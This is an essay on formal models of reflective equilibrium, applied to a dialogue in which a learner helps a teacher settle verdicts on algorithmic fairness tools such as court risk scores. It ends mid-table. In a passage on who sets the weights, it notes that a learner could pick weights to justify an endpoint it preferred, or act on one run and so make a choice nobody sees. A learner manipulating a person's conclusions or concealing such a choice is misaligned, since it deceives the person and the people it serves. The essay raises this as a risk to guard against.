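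Different weights would have produced different endpoints from the same three verdicts:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | She accepts the principle and reverses the court verdict |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | She keeps all three verdicts and rejects the principle |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | She accepts the principle and keeps the court verdict, which contradicts it |

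The program adopts the principle only if systematicity has more than 0.4 times the weight of account. It then reverses the court verdict only if account outweighs faithfulness. The 0.4 threshold comes from this teacher's commitments and could shift if she answered differently. The last row shows that the loop can stop at a contradiction, because consistency is not one of the three scores. Beisbart and colleagues treat consistency as a further requirement that an endpoint must meet to count as an equilibrium.

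### A rival principle in the pool

The teacher had to give up her court verdict partly because the pool contained only one principle. Suppose we add the principle that a tool is fair if and only if its flag precision is the same in every group. Suppose also that flag precision is unequal in the loan tool and the exam software, but is 80% for both groups in the court tool. The new principle then implies all three of her verdicts. With the first set of weights, it scores 0.992 when the program looks for a theory, compared with 0.944 for the false-alarm principle. The program adopts the precision principle, she keeps every verdict, and the final score is a perfect 1.

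Whether this teacher calls the court tool unfair therefore depends on whether someone thought of flag precision. The scores would not have revealed the omission, since the endpoint without that principle scored 0.994. If the learner writes the pool, it can cause the reversal just by leaving out a principle, without saying anything false or making an arithmetic error.

Adding principles freely causes the opposite problem. Someone could add "a tool is unfair if its false-alarm rates differ between groups, except in court". This principle also implies all three verdicts and earns a perfect score, because the score depends on the number of principles and not on how complicated each one is. Beisbart and colleagues recognise this and suggest keeping complicated principles out of the pool. But one teacher might have a good reason to treat courts differently, while another might be excusing a verdict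 she does not want to give up. The formula gives both the same score, so a person has to decide whether the exception is reasonable.

### Why the loop ends, and where it can get stuck

The loop always ends. At each step the program chooses the option with the highest Z, and the current state is always one of the options, so Z never falls. If the current state ties for the highest Z, the program stays there. It therefore moves only when doing so raises Z, and it cannot return to a state it has left. A finite pool allows only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments, so the program must eventually stop.

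The program may still miss the best combination, as it does for the teacher in the second row of the weights table. Her endpoint, with all three verdicts kept and the principle rejected, has a Z of 0.9625. By the same weights, accepting the principle and reversing the court verdict would score 0.994. The program cannot reach that combination because it changes the theory and the commitments in turn, and either change alone would lower Z. Switching to the principle while she still holds her old commitments would lower it to 0.8125, and reversing the court verdict while the theory is still a list of her verdicts would lower it to 0.909.

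Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compare the search to a chessboard on which every square is a combination of theory and commitments. The program can check every square in its current row or column, but never the whole board. Getting stuck on a lower-scoring square is a failure only by the model's own standard. The teacher might well prefer that endpoint, since she has not had to abandon any verdict to reach it.

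Beisbart and colleagues tested how often the loop gets stuck with two sets of simulations. They first ran it from 500 random sets of starting commitments, using one network of seven sentences and their usual weights. It reached a global optimum in 95% of runs, and 75% of those optima were full equilibria (about 71% of all runs). They then ran it another 500 times with random weights, using the starting commitments from their worked examples. The rates fell to 88% and 65%.

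Freivogel and Cacean tried a much wider range of conditions, with 576,000 combinations of model version, network, starting commitments and weights, and pools of six to nine sentences and their negations. For the original version of the model, their chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points* reports that about 76% of endpoints were global optima, but the loop reached only 49% of all global optima. Only about 9% of endpoints were full equilibria. The weights explain part of the difference from the earlier results. Beisbart and colleagues gave systematicity a large weight and account a small one, and the loop tends to do better with such weights.

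According to the chapter *Consistency*, about 73% of the original model's endpoints had consistent commitments, compared with roughly 55% of the random starting commitments. So the loop does remove contradictions, but a learner should not assume that none are left when the loop stops.

### When two endpoints are equally good

Beisbart and colleagues' third example, case C, has a symmetrical starting point. The teacher accepts five verdicts (a, b, c, d and e), and the pool also contains two principles, P and Q. P implies a, b and c and contradicts d. Q implies c, d and e and contradicts b. Each principle therefore fits three verdicts, conflicts with one and has no bearing on one. P and Q also contradict each other, so no theory can include both. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

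In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the loop makes four changes before it stops:

| Step | Change | Z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theory becomes Q together with a | 0.9705 |
| 2 | The teacher reverses b, accepts Q and rejects P | 0.9867 |
| 3 | The theory drops a and keeps only Q | 0.9908 |
| 4 | The teacher withdraws a | 0.9918 |

The program adds verdict *a* to the theory and later removes it because the account score squares its penalties. At step 1, Q fits her verdicts poorly, and leaving out *a* would raise D from 1.6 to 2.6, which increases its square by 4.2. By step 3 she has changed her commitments to suit the theory, so leaving out *a* raises D only from 0 to 1. Its square increases by just 1, and the gain in simplicity outweighs that. Freivogel and Cacean point out in their *Introduction* that nothing motivates the squaring. If the scores fell linearly instead,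 the program would choose a single principle at step 1.

The teacher loses verdict a at step 4 for a gain of 0.001. She would have kept it if whoever set the weights had moved 0.02 from systematicity to faithfulness. If the learner reported only the endpoint, she would not see how close this decision was.

The program had already made a more important choice at random. At step 1, the theory made up of P and e scored exactly as well as the theory made up of Q and a, so the program picked between them randomly. Had it picked P and e, the loop would have ended with P as the only principle, d reversed and e withdrawn. Both possible endpoints are full equilibria with the same final score, but they differ on b, on d and on which principle is right. The same learner could therefore question the same teacher twice, receive identical answers, and end up with opposite rules.

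A small change to her answers would remove the tie. In case D, the teacher begins with the opposite verdict on d, so P no longer contradicts any of her verdicts, and the loop always ends with P. It would therefore be reasonable to ask a teacher in case C to reconsider b and d, the verdicts on which P and Q disagree, before choosing at random. Beisbart and colleagues mention the option of following every branch when there is a tie. Simulations that do so can measure how often one starting point leads to several endpoints.

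### What the learner computes and what the teacher approves

In the model, one person does all the work. In a dialogue, the learner can do the calculations, but a calculation does not commit the teacher to anything. A sensible division would be:

| Stage | The learner may | The teacher must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Suggest principles and work out what each implies | The wording of each principle, and the facts and arguments that link it to cases |
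| Choosing a theory | Score the candidates and show the best ones | Which principle to try |
| Revising commitments | Find every conflict and calculate what each repair would cost | Every reversed, withdrawn or added commitment |
| Stopping | Check that no single step would raise the score | The endpoint as a statement of her own view |

Added commitments need as much attention as reversed ones. A full equilibrium requires the teacher to accept everything the theory implies, and the faithfulness score doesn't penalize the program for adding commitments. A principle she accepted because of three tools might imply verdicts on thirty others in the pool. The learner could record these verdicts as her considered judgments even though nobody had asked her about them. It should mark them as predictions until she has looked at the cases.

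The teacher can also refuse a proposal, which the model does not allow for. The dialogue still ends if the learner proposes only changes that raise Z and never repeats a proposal she has refused, because every change she accepts raises the score. But a teacher may also want to make changes of her own. She might restore the court verdict an hour after reversing it because the new position feels wrong. That can lower Z, and the dialogue could then cycle through the same positions without ending. It would be a bad idea to forbid such changes just to guarantee an end, since reflection is supposed to produce second thoughts. It is better for the learner to record the reversal, tell her that she has been in this position before, and ask what has changed.

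Deciding who should set the weights is harder. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, the weights depend on the topic, or each person is free to choose them. They warn that if people may choose freely, the method can accommodate a great many changes of mind and provides little specific guidance.

The same three verdicts led to three endpoints under three sets of weights, which is a strong reason not to let the learner choose the weights. A learner that chose them could justify whichever endpoint it preferred. It could also lower the weight of faithfulness, which offers some protection against being talked out of one's views. The teacher is not well placed to choose numbers either, because hardly anyone has an opinion on whether account should count for 0.55 or 0.75, but she can compare the endpoints that different weights lead to.

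The people in charge could therefore fix a range of weights before anyone gives a verdict and have the learner report every endpoint it finds within the range. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets of weights lead to exactly the same series of revisions, with no random choices, then so does every mixture of them. So if the extreme settings in the range agree in this way, the learner does not need to check the ones in between. If they disagree, the teacher should see the different endpoints side by side and choose between them herself.

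### What the model leaves out

The pool has to be complete before the loop starts. If the teacher thinks of a new case or principle halfway through, someone has to enlarge the pool and run the loop again. Enlarging the pool raises N, which can change the result even if the new sentences have nothing to do with the dispute. For example, the teacher kept her three verdicts under weights of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. Suppose the pool gains two sentences about hospital waiting lists, on which she has no view and which no argument connects to the other sentences. N rises from 4 to 6, each mismatch between theory and verdicts lowers the score by less, and the false-alarm principle scores 0.965 against the list's 0.961. The program then reverses her verdict on the court tool. No sensible person would change her mind about a court for this reason, so the size of the pool should not affect the outcome in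 this way.

The systematicity score has another flaw, which Freivogel and Cacean describe in their *Summary*. It gives every theory with one principle the same score, however little the principle covers. In the four-sentence example, suppose the teacher holds the same three verdicts but also rejects the false-alarm principle from the start. With weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the loop ends with "the court tool is fair" as the whole theory, which leaves her with no view on the loan tool or the exam software. Freivogel and Cacean discuss several alternative measures, but none meets all six requirements they set out.

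The arguments are fixed as well, so the teacher cannot reject a step from a principle to a case. She may accept that false-alarm rates should be equal but deny that the court tool's rates are known, because new arrests are a poor measure of new crimes. Adding that objection to the model would mean rebuilding the network. The model therefore describes narrow equilibrium, since background theories can enter only as fixed constraints. A teacher would have to question her assumptions about policing before the loop began.

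The model also gives every commitment equal importance, so a teacher who is certain about the court tool and hesitant about the exam software gets the same result as one who is equally sure of both. Beisbart and colleagues left out degrees of confidence to keep the model simple, but consider them easy to add. A learner that stored each teacher's confidence with her verdicts would already have the information needed to add them.

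The full search soon becomes impractical as the pool of sentences grows. A reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem uses 25 sentences, not counting negations. Freivogel and Cacean calculate that with a pool this size, the program would have to compare about 850 billion candidates to revise the commitments once. They therefore also tested versions that change one sentence at a time, which is closer to how a conversation works. In the version that otherwise kept the original formulas, only about 33% of endpoints were global optima, and the share fell as the pool grew. A real dialogue about fairness would probably involve more than 25 sentences, and the simulations only covered pools of up to nine.

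## Deciding what gives way when a principle and a verdict conflict

The scores in the formal model show what would be lost with each revision, but not whether the revision would be right. To judge that, the teacher needs reasons, which depend on whether she proposes to set the verdict aside, replace the principle, change the principle's scope, or postpone the case.

### Four possible responses

Philosophers call it "biting the bullet" when someone gives up a verdict to keep a principle. This makes sense if the principle explains many verdicts she is sure of and she can see what misled her about this one. For example, she may have condemned a tool after reading about one innocent man it flagged, then realised that a similar story would have turned her against any tool. But she may also be dismissing a case that exposed a fault in the principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's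 entry on reflective equilibrium, Catherine Elgin gives people's initial commitments some priority because she worries that someone could make a set of beliefs fit together just by disregarding whatever did not fit. Before recording the change, the learner should ask the person what caused her mistake, whether the same cause affected any verdict she is keeping, and whether she now holds the opposite verdict or has no view.

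The case for replacing a principle is mostly logical, since one clear counterexample refutes a principle meant to hold for every tool. But she may be less sure of the counterexample than of the principle, and dropping the principle leaves the verdicts it explained without support. The learner should review those verdicts with her under the proposed replacement. It should also ask whether a breach of the old principle would still worry her, because a principle that makes a poor requirement can still be a useful warning sign.

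She can often keep part of both the principle and the verdict by changing the principle's scope. She can narrow it, for example by requiring equal false-alarm rates only where a flag leads to detention, or widen it from race to age if unequal rates between age groups bother her as much. An exception that only removes the awkward case is a bad reason to narrow the principle, and she has widened it too far if no real tool could satisfy it. The learner should ask her why the boundary belongs where she has put it, and her answer must be something other than wanting to keep her verdict. Then it should show her a new case on each side of the boundary and get her verdicts before telling her what the principle implies.

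The teacher is right to postpone a decision when a missing fact could change her mind, such as how well arrests track offending. But the court keeps flagging people while she waits, so in practice she is accepting the current tool. A teacher who postpones every hard case will end up with principles that fit her verdicts only because she has removed the verdicts that didn't fit. The learner should ask which fact she is waiting for, how each possible answer would affect her verdict, and what the court should do until then. If no fact would help, the learner should record the conflict as unresolved.

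### Forty people with coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a single verdict to reject almost every statistical principle of fairness. In his example, each person receives a coin at random and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. Every coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads for anyone who scores above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden's verdict is that this predictor is perfectly fair.

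Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates. Then 9 + 1 = 10 of the 20 people in room A get heads, and 6 + 4 = 10 of the 20 in room B do.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Miss rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
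| Flag precision | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| Unflagged people whose coins land tails | 7 of 8 = 87.5% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False-alarm rate divided by miss rate | 3 | 1 |
| Overall error rate | 4 of 20 = 20% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Share flagged | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Flags per heads person | 1.2 | 1 |
| Average score of heads people | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of tails people | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

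Each row shows a figure that a proposed or discussed criterion of fairness requires to be the same in both rooms. The predictor violates all ten criteria. It satisfies only one criterion on Hedden's list, calibration within groups, which means that 75% of the people who score 0.75 are heads people, and likewise for the other scores. The error rates differ because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B are close to even.

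The base rates are equal here, so the impossibility results do not explain the violations. A predictor that gave everyone a score of 0.5 would satisfy calibration and both balance conditions, but it would ignore the labels and be useless.

Hedden keeps the verdict and drops both principles that the teacher tried on the court tool, since neither the false-alarm rate nor flag precision is equal between the rooms. He allows that a violation can be some evidence of unfairness, for instance because it may indicate that a tool relies on group membership. He also separates the fairness of a prediction from the fairness of what people do with it. A teacher who agrees with him about the coins can therefore still object to the court's treatment of group A, as long as she objects to how the court uses the flags.

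Calibration survives the example, but this counts only weakly in its favour. The labels give the true chances, so the scores are bound to be calibrated. No label appears in both rooms, so the example doesn't test whether a score means the same thing in each. Hedden grants that the coins provide no positive argument for calibration, but he offers a separate one. If a score corresponded to different chances in different groups, using it would seem to treat people differently because of their group.

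Calibration can also conflict with another popular principle, that a predictor should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and each coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. The predictor can calibrate its scores only by considering which room each coin is in. Hedden is inclined to keep calibration and give up the requirement to ignore groups.

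### Why people may not be like coins

A defendant's chance of reoffending can't be measured through repeated trials, so tools like COMPAS estimate it from what other people with similar features did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that this makes a moral difference. A coin's label describes that coin alone, so they think Hedden has shown only that the criteria are unnecessary for predictions about a person that use nobody else's data. They compare this to discovering a healthy red whale, which refutes the claim that all healthy whales are blue, though blueness might still be necessary for health in another kind of whale.

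Viganò and colleagues explain why the boundary matters by appealing to a duty to treat people as individuals. They imagine a car insurer that could set a driver's premium with either of two algorithms. One uses only her own record, and the other uses the records of many people, including some who are similar to her in age, for example. She can complain that the second makes her pay for how other people drive. The duty can give way to stronger reasons, so an emergency doctor may use statistics about other patients to save a life.

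Frederick Schauer doubts that evidence about one person differs clearly from data about other people, because both support a prediction only through generalisations. Viganò and colleagues answer that tossing one coin a thousand times is different from tossing a thousand coins once each. They also consider the objection that if predictions from other people's data are already unfair, no further criterion is needed. They reply that the benefits may justify such a prediction, but perhaps only if the harm from its errors is proportionate across groups. Equal false-alarm and miss rates might make it proportionate.

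This changes the scope for a reason that does not depend on the disputed verdict. It also partly postpones the question, because Viganò and colleagues leave open which criterion, if any, these predictions must satisfy.

I would draw the boundary elsewhere.

In a second version of Hedden's example, an algorithm gives real people scores that match their true chances of something like reoffending, and the people are then randomly assigned to two rooms. Even if the algorithm had learned from other people's records and its false-alarm rates differed between the rooms, it is hard to see how it would wrong anyone because of their room. The more important difference between the rooms and race may be that the rooms have no history. Hedden notes that race, unlike room membership, has been a basis of oppression and influences the features that predictors use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of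 Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone tie unfairness to this kind of disadvantage. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

### Doubts about calibration and about simple examples

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) attacks the argument that calibration gives a score the same meaning for everyone. In her example, a score of 8 is supposed to indicate an 80% chance of some outcome, and the scores are calibrated by race and by age. But 92.5% of the men who score 8 have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of the women. Emily, who also scores 8, is white, 20 and female. Her chance is 80% if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% if by sex, and 70% if by all three. We cannot determine from calibration by race which figure is hers.

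A teacher might respond by widening the principle to require calibrated scores for every group. Hu shows that only a perfect predictor could meet this requirement, because for any other predictor we can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong. She concludes that defenders of calibration need a different argument, not that calibration is worthless.

Hu also warns that verdicts about simple examples may not apply to real tools, because the people in these examples have only one or two features. She discusses a case by Benjamin Eva in which a tool gives drivers a risk score of 5% if their credit is good and 10% if it is bad. The true risk for young drivers is 3.75% either way, while for old drivers it is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. The scores are not calibrated by age, but the errors favour young drivers when credit is good and old drivers when it is bad. Eva judges the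 tool fair to both groups, so he rejects calibration as a requirement. Hu instead doubts the verdict that the tool is fair. Credit does not predict a young driver's risk, and we may excuse the tool for using it only because the example offers little else.

Like Eva's argument, *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* keeps a verdict and drops the principle, but its verdict comes from a more familiar practice. The chapter argues that people do not think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that algorithms should not face a different standard.

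### Using the coins to question a teacher

Suppose a teacher believes that the court tool is unfair because its false-alarm rates are 20% and 5%, but agrees that the coin predictor is fair although its rates are 30% and 40%. She cannot keep both verdicts and the principle that unequal rates are always unfair. The learner should ask which difference between the two cases matters to her, and then change the coin example one feature at a time. It should not tell her that the coin example settles whether the court tool is fair.

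| Change to the coin example | What matters if she now finds it unfair |
|---|---|
| Everyone the predictor flags spends a night in a cell | What a flag leads to |
| The predictor estimates each person's chance from other people's results | Whose data the prediction uses |
| The rooms separate two social groups, one with a history of mistreatment | The history of the groups |

Each answer suggests a different way to narrow the principle. If no single change affects her verdict, the features may matter only in combination, which the learner can also test. If changing them together doesn't affect it either, she has some reason to reconsider her verdict on the court tool.

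### When no rewording keeps every criterion

Unlike the groups in the coin example, the court's groups have different base rates, so the impossibility results rule out some ways of avoiding the conflict. *The impossibility of “fairness”* (Miconi, 2017) extends these results to three sets of criteria. The first requires both groups to have the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate. The second requires that flags be equally reliable in both groups, and likewise decisions not to flag. The third requires the same number of flags per actual case in both groups. When base rates differ, an imperfect predictor, whether a person or a program, can satisfy at most one of these sets.

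The court tool satisfies the last set because it flags as many people as are rearrested in each group, 500 in group A and 200 in group B. It fails the first set because its false-alarm rates differ between the groups. It also fails the second because 20% of unflagged people are rearrested in group A but only 5% in group B, even though 80% of flagged people are rearrested in both groups.

A teacher contradicts herself if she requires every tool to meet all three sets of criteria but believes a court could fairly use some imperfect tool on these groups. The learner can point this out before showing her any cases. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof about approximate fairness shows that loosening the criteria slightly will not remove the contradiction.

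The teacher can require equal false-alarm rates only for detention and equal flag precision only for offers of support, but then she gives up each criterion outside its area. She can also weaken a criterion, for example by requiring Spanning instead of full calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*. It follows from calibration and is compatible with equal false-alarm and miss rates in nontrivial cases. Or she can keep every criterion and conclude that any such tool is partly unfair, which means giving up her belief that the court could use a fair one.

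Postponing the decision helps only if new facts could show that the proof's conditions don't hold. Better data might show, for example, that the groups offend at the same rate and that policing produced the difference in arrests. Waiting for a better definition of fairness would be pointless if she expects it to satisfy all the old ones.

### Whether intuitive verdicts deserve any trust

All of this assumes that a verdict can count against a principle. Brandt challenges that assumption when he objects to relying on initial confidence, and Peter Singer uses work by Joshua Greene and colleagues to suggest why confident verdicts might mislead us. Greene's team found that brain areas associated with emotion are more active when people consider pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they consider similar but less personal cases. Singer suggests that we inherited strong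 reactions to close-range violence because our ancestors faced it for a very long time, and that such reactions may therefore be weak evidence about right and wrong.

*Against Reflective Equilibrium*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, develops a more general argument from Greene's later work:

1. Judgments that people do not infer from other beliefs come indirectly from fast mental processes.
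2. Reflective equilibrium finds principles that describe how these processes work, and generalises them.
3. Fast processes sacrifice accuracy for speed, and are accurate enough only for ordinary purposes.
4. They will therefore go wrong in some range of cases, although we cannot yet say exactly which.
5. So reflective equilibrium will predictably lead to some false conclusions.

Greene is especially worried about unfamiliar problems that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us for. Comparing false-alarm rates between two groups of defendants is plausibly one such problem.

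One reply is to filter the judgments more strictly, excluding those that fast processes are likely to distort. But according to the lecture notes, this would leave nothing substantial to work with in unfamiliar cases, which is a serious problem for a dialogue about new technology. The argument about distortion would also undermine debatable principles that people find intuitive, so it gives the teacher no reason to favor her principle over her verdict.

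Another reply is to allow the judgments but correct them with background theories, including psychology. This makes the second step of the argument doubtful, because wide reflective equilibrium does more than generalise first reactions. A teacher who learns about Greene's findings can give her verdict less weight. However, knowing about a bias may not remove it, as reflection did not reduce the order effects found among philosophers. A safer method is for the learner to present the same figures in different ways and compare the teacher's answers. Peter Railton goes further and disputes the third step, arguing that fast processes need not be unreliable in unfamiliar circumstances.

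The reply I find most persuasive is that critics also depend on moral judgments.

 

Singer says it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and another only in the last two hundred years. Most people would agree, but no brain scan could establish this. It is a moral judgment, as is deciding whether a defendant's group is relevant. The psychology is a good reason to give less weight to verdicts on unfamiliar cases and to check them against verdicts on familiar ones, but not to ignore them.

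### The charge of conservatism

Reflective equilibrium starts from what people already think, so it may also end close to it. Michael DePaul distinguishes a conservative form, which favours initial beliefs, from a radical form, which allows people to abandon them, as someone won over by Marx or Nietzsche might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the radical form as closer to what Rawls and Daniels intended. Elgin takes a position between the two, giving initial commitments some priority but accepting that an idea with no initial support can sometimes displace them.

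So a dialogue could easily be conservative, even though the method does not have to be. If the learner always suggests the smallest repair, the teacher may spend hours adjusting false-alarm rates without considering whether a court should detain anyone because of a prediction. The learner should therefore sometimes present a complete rival view, with the best arguments for it, even when no single conflict requires such a large change.

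## Testing whether the endpoint depends on the starting point

If a dialogue tends to end close to where it began, teachers who begin far apart will probably end far apart. Two people can reason carefully, each remove every conflict between their own principles and verdicts, and still hold opposite views because they began with different judgments. Reflective equilibrium would count both views as justified. Peter Singer raised this objection against Rawls in 1974, and Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath repeated it in 2010, concluding that the method is too weak an account of justification. Folke Tersman, who defends the method, calls this the most troubling objection to it.

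### How differences survive careful reasoning

Freivogel's doctoral thesis on the method, *Virtuously Circular* (2023), describes a simple procedure that preserves almost everything a person starts with. If her judgments contradict each other, she drops as few as possible to make them consistent. From the rest, she picks a smallest set that implies all the others and makes it her theory. Then she accepts whatever else the theory implies. Her principles and verdicts now fit perfectly, but she has hardly changed her mind, and someone who began with the opposite view of the court tool could do the same. Freivogel uses the procedure as a baseline and does not attribute it to any philosopher. Nothing in it pushes a person to adopt a broad principle that she does not already hold.

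Defenders often reply that wide equilibrium adds background theories, and Norman Daniels thought disagreements about these would be easier to settle than disagreements about moral judgments. Two teachers who disagree about the court tool may really disagree about how well arrests track offending, which criminologists can study. But Daniels did not claim this would always work, and Carson Strong objects that the bias behind a person's verdicts can also shape her background theories. A teacher who distrusts group A may well believe a theory of crime that supports her distrust.

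Kelly and McGrath also distinguish two meanings of "convergence". A person converges if her starting point allows only one endpoint, and a group converges if its members reach the same endpoint from different starting points. Group convergence isn't guaranteed if any member could reach more than one endpoint. Kelly and McGrath grant for the sake of argument that each person converges, but deny that groups do.

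### 26,000 random starting points

Freivogel (2023) tested both claims in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, using the formal model of Beisbart and colleagues. He generated 13,000 random networks, each with seven sentences without content (plus their negations) and five to eight arguments. For each network he drew two random sets of starting commitments, as if two people were thinking about the same topic, which gave 26,000 starting points. He set the weights at 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness because these values often led to full equilibria, the only endpoints he counted.

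Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those (77%) led to exactly one. So a person who reached a full equilibrium usually converged on a single one. Pairs of people converged much less often. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) had the same one. Freivogel considers this respectable for random inputs, but expects larger groups to converge less often.

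He then looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two people's commitments are compatible if someone could accept all of them together without contradiction. Among pairs in which both people reached a full equilibrium, 7% had compatible starting commitments and 31% had compatible endpoints. About 27% of the incompatible starts led to compatible endpoints, and 17% of the compatible starts led to incompatible ones. These pairs lost compatibility because the only theories that covered both people's commitments were too complicated to score well, so each person chose a simpler theory that contradicted the other's.

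The rise in compatible pairs from 7% to 31% overstates how far people moved towards each other. Many random starting points are self-contradictory, and a pair is automatically incompatible if either member's position contradicts itself. A full equilibrium is always consistent, so some pairs became compatible only because each person had resolved her own contradictions.

Freivogel's similarity score is more informative. It compares two people's views sentence by sentence, subtracting most when they contradict each other and half as much when only one of them has a view. The average rose from 0.46 at the start to 0.57 at the end. Two people who agreed on four of the seven sentences and contradicted each other on the rest would score 0.57, so a good deal of disagreement remained.

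The most extreme version of the objection is that the method allows anything. Sem de Maagt suggested that there might be as many endpoints as starting points. Freivogel tested this by running the program on 30 networks, from all 2,186 possible starting points in each. In the median network, the 870 starting points that reached a full equilibrium led to only 22 different endpoints, so de Maagt's suggestion is wrong for this model.

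In all 30 networks, however, every sentence was accepted in some endpoint, and so was its negation. The model rules out most combinations of views, but it does not settle any individual question if people can start anywhere. Only 8 of 30,879 starting points led to several endpoints that together included every sentence and its negation.

### Why simplicity brings people together and faithfulness keeps them apart

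Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. In the table, the weights are for account, systematicity and faithfulness, in that order.

| Weights | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs, start and end | Average similarity, start and end | Median number of endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18%, 57% | 0.59, 0.67 | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7%, 31% | 0.46, 0.57 | 22 |
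| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31% | 5%, 31% | 0.53, 0.59 | 32 |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24% | 13%, 30% | 0.56, 0.57 | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13%, 23% | 0.54, 0.55 | 55 |

The starting figures vary because different weights bring different pairs to a full equilibrium.

Freivogel attributes most of the agreement to systematicity, and the number of endpoints supports this. In the top three rows, faithfulness stays at 0.10 and the number of endpoints doubles from 16 to 32 as systematicity falls from 0.55 to 0.20. This is because a theory with one principle gets the full systematicity score, and seven sentences with their negations allow at most 14 such theories. If the scores strongly favour single principles, hundreds of starting points have to share a few endpoints. But the share of pairs with the same endpoint falls from 34% to 27% and then rises to 31%, so systematicity does not reliably lead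 two particular people to the same endpoint.

Faithfulness has the opposite effect, because it penalises a person for each starting commitment she gives up. Between the third and fourth rows, faithfulness rises from 0.10 to 0.25 while systematicity stays at 0.20. Fewer pairs share an endpoint, and the gain in similarity almost disappears. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, since account has to fall when faithfulness rises.

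If a learner gave faithfulness no weight in order to produce agreement, the scores would no longer depend on where anyone started, but they would also give no reason to prefer a principle to its opposite. Freivogel and Cacean explain in their *Introduction* that they excluded this setting because it makes every one-sentence theory, together with whatever it implies, a global optimum.

Another chapter of their technical report, *General Ensemble Properties*, shows a milder form of the same problem. With the original scoring, 62% of the simulated setups had more than one global optimum. The number of optima grew with the weight on systematicity, and the optima were further apart when faithfulness had less weight. So a strong preference for simple theories leads to fewer endpoints overall, but more equally good ones for a given starting point.

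The technical report also gives a reason not to expect Freivogel's figures in a real dialogue. He counted only full equilibria, because he thinks objectionable results matter for the method only if they occur at its best endpoints. That is reasonable when defending a theory of justification, but a learner will often have to work with endpoints that are not full equilibria. Full equilibria were rare across the wider range of weights, and according to *Full RE States* they became rarer as the pool of sentences grew. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used a different model, which represented a whole community, and found it "surprisingly difficult" for its members to converge on a few equilibria, even though each member was guaranteed to reach one.

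### Whether several justified endpoints are enough

Freivogel concludes that several conflicting endpoints can be justified, as Catherine Elgin and others had already accepted, but the simulations show that this does not make everything justified. He proposes reporting each equilibrium with the sentences, arguments, starting commitments and weights that produced it, so that two people who end in different places can look for the source of the difference.

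This is a good answer to de Maagt, but it is less useful to a learner that must act on one endpoint. A philosopher can leave the choice between two theories of fairness open for years, but a court has to decide which defendants to flag this week. Suppose one endpoint requires equal false-alarm rates and the other requires equal flag precision. Under the first, the court might flag the 120 extra people in group B. They could reasonably ask why the court chose the rule that harms them, and telling them that both rules were coherent would not answer the question.

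Freivogel notes that a lack of convergence is less of a problem if the method justifies a person in holding a view, rather than the view itself. In that case, two teachers who reach different principles may each be entitled to hold them, but not to impose them on defendants.

A pluralist could reply that institutions often choose between reasonable rules, by vote or through an appointed official. That seems right, but the vote or the appointment provides the reason for the choice, and the equilibrium only provides the options. The learner must therefore report that there were options. If it runs one dialogue and acts on the result, it makes the choice itself without anyone being able to tell.

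Freivogel also suggests that people who find they have reached very different endpoints should doubt that they have finished, and reconsider. His model can't show what would happen next, because the simulated people never meet. He leaves open whether such meetings would produce consensus or polarisation.

### Restarting the dialogue from different principles

A learner can look for other endpoints by repeating the dialogue with a different principle at the start.

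1. Before the first run, the people in charge list the principles to start from. The list should include some that the teacher finds unattractive.
2. In each run, the learner begins with the same recorded verdicts but presents a different principle first. The teacher decides what to revise, and may reject the principle.
3. When she wants no further revisions, the learner records the endpoint.
4. After the last run, the learner counts the distinct endpoints and notes how many runs led to each.
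5. It then reports which verdicts appear in every endpoint, which appear in some and conflict with none, and which change from one endpoint to another.

Here is an invented illustration. A teacher thinks that a bank's loan tool and some exam software are unfair, and that a hiring tool and the court tool are fair. She has no view yet on a tool that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. The learner has three principles, each of which makes a tool fair if and only if some figure is equal in both groups. They imply the following verdicts:

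| Tool | Her first verdict | Equal false-alarm rates | Equal flag precision | Equal shares flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam software | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
| Loan tool | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
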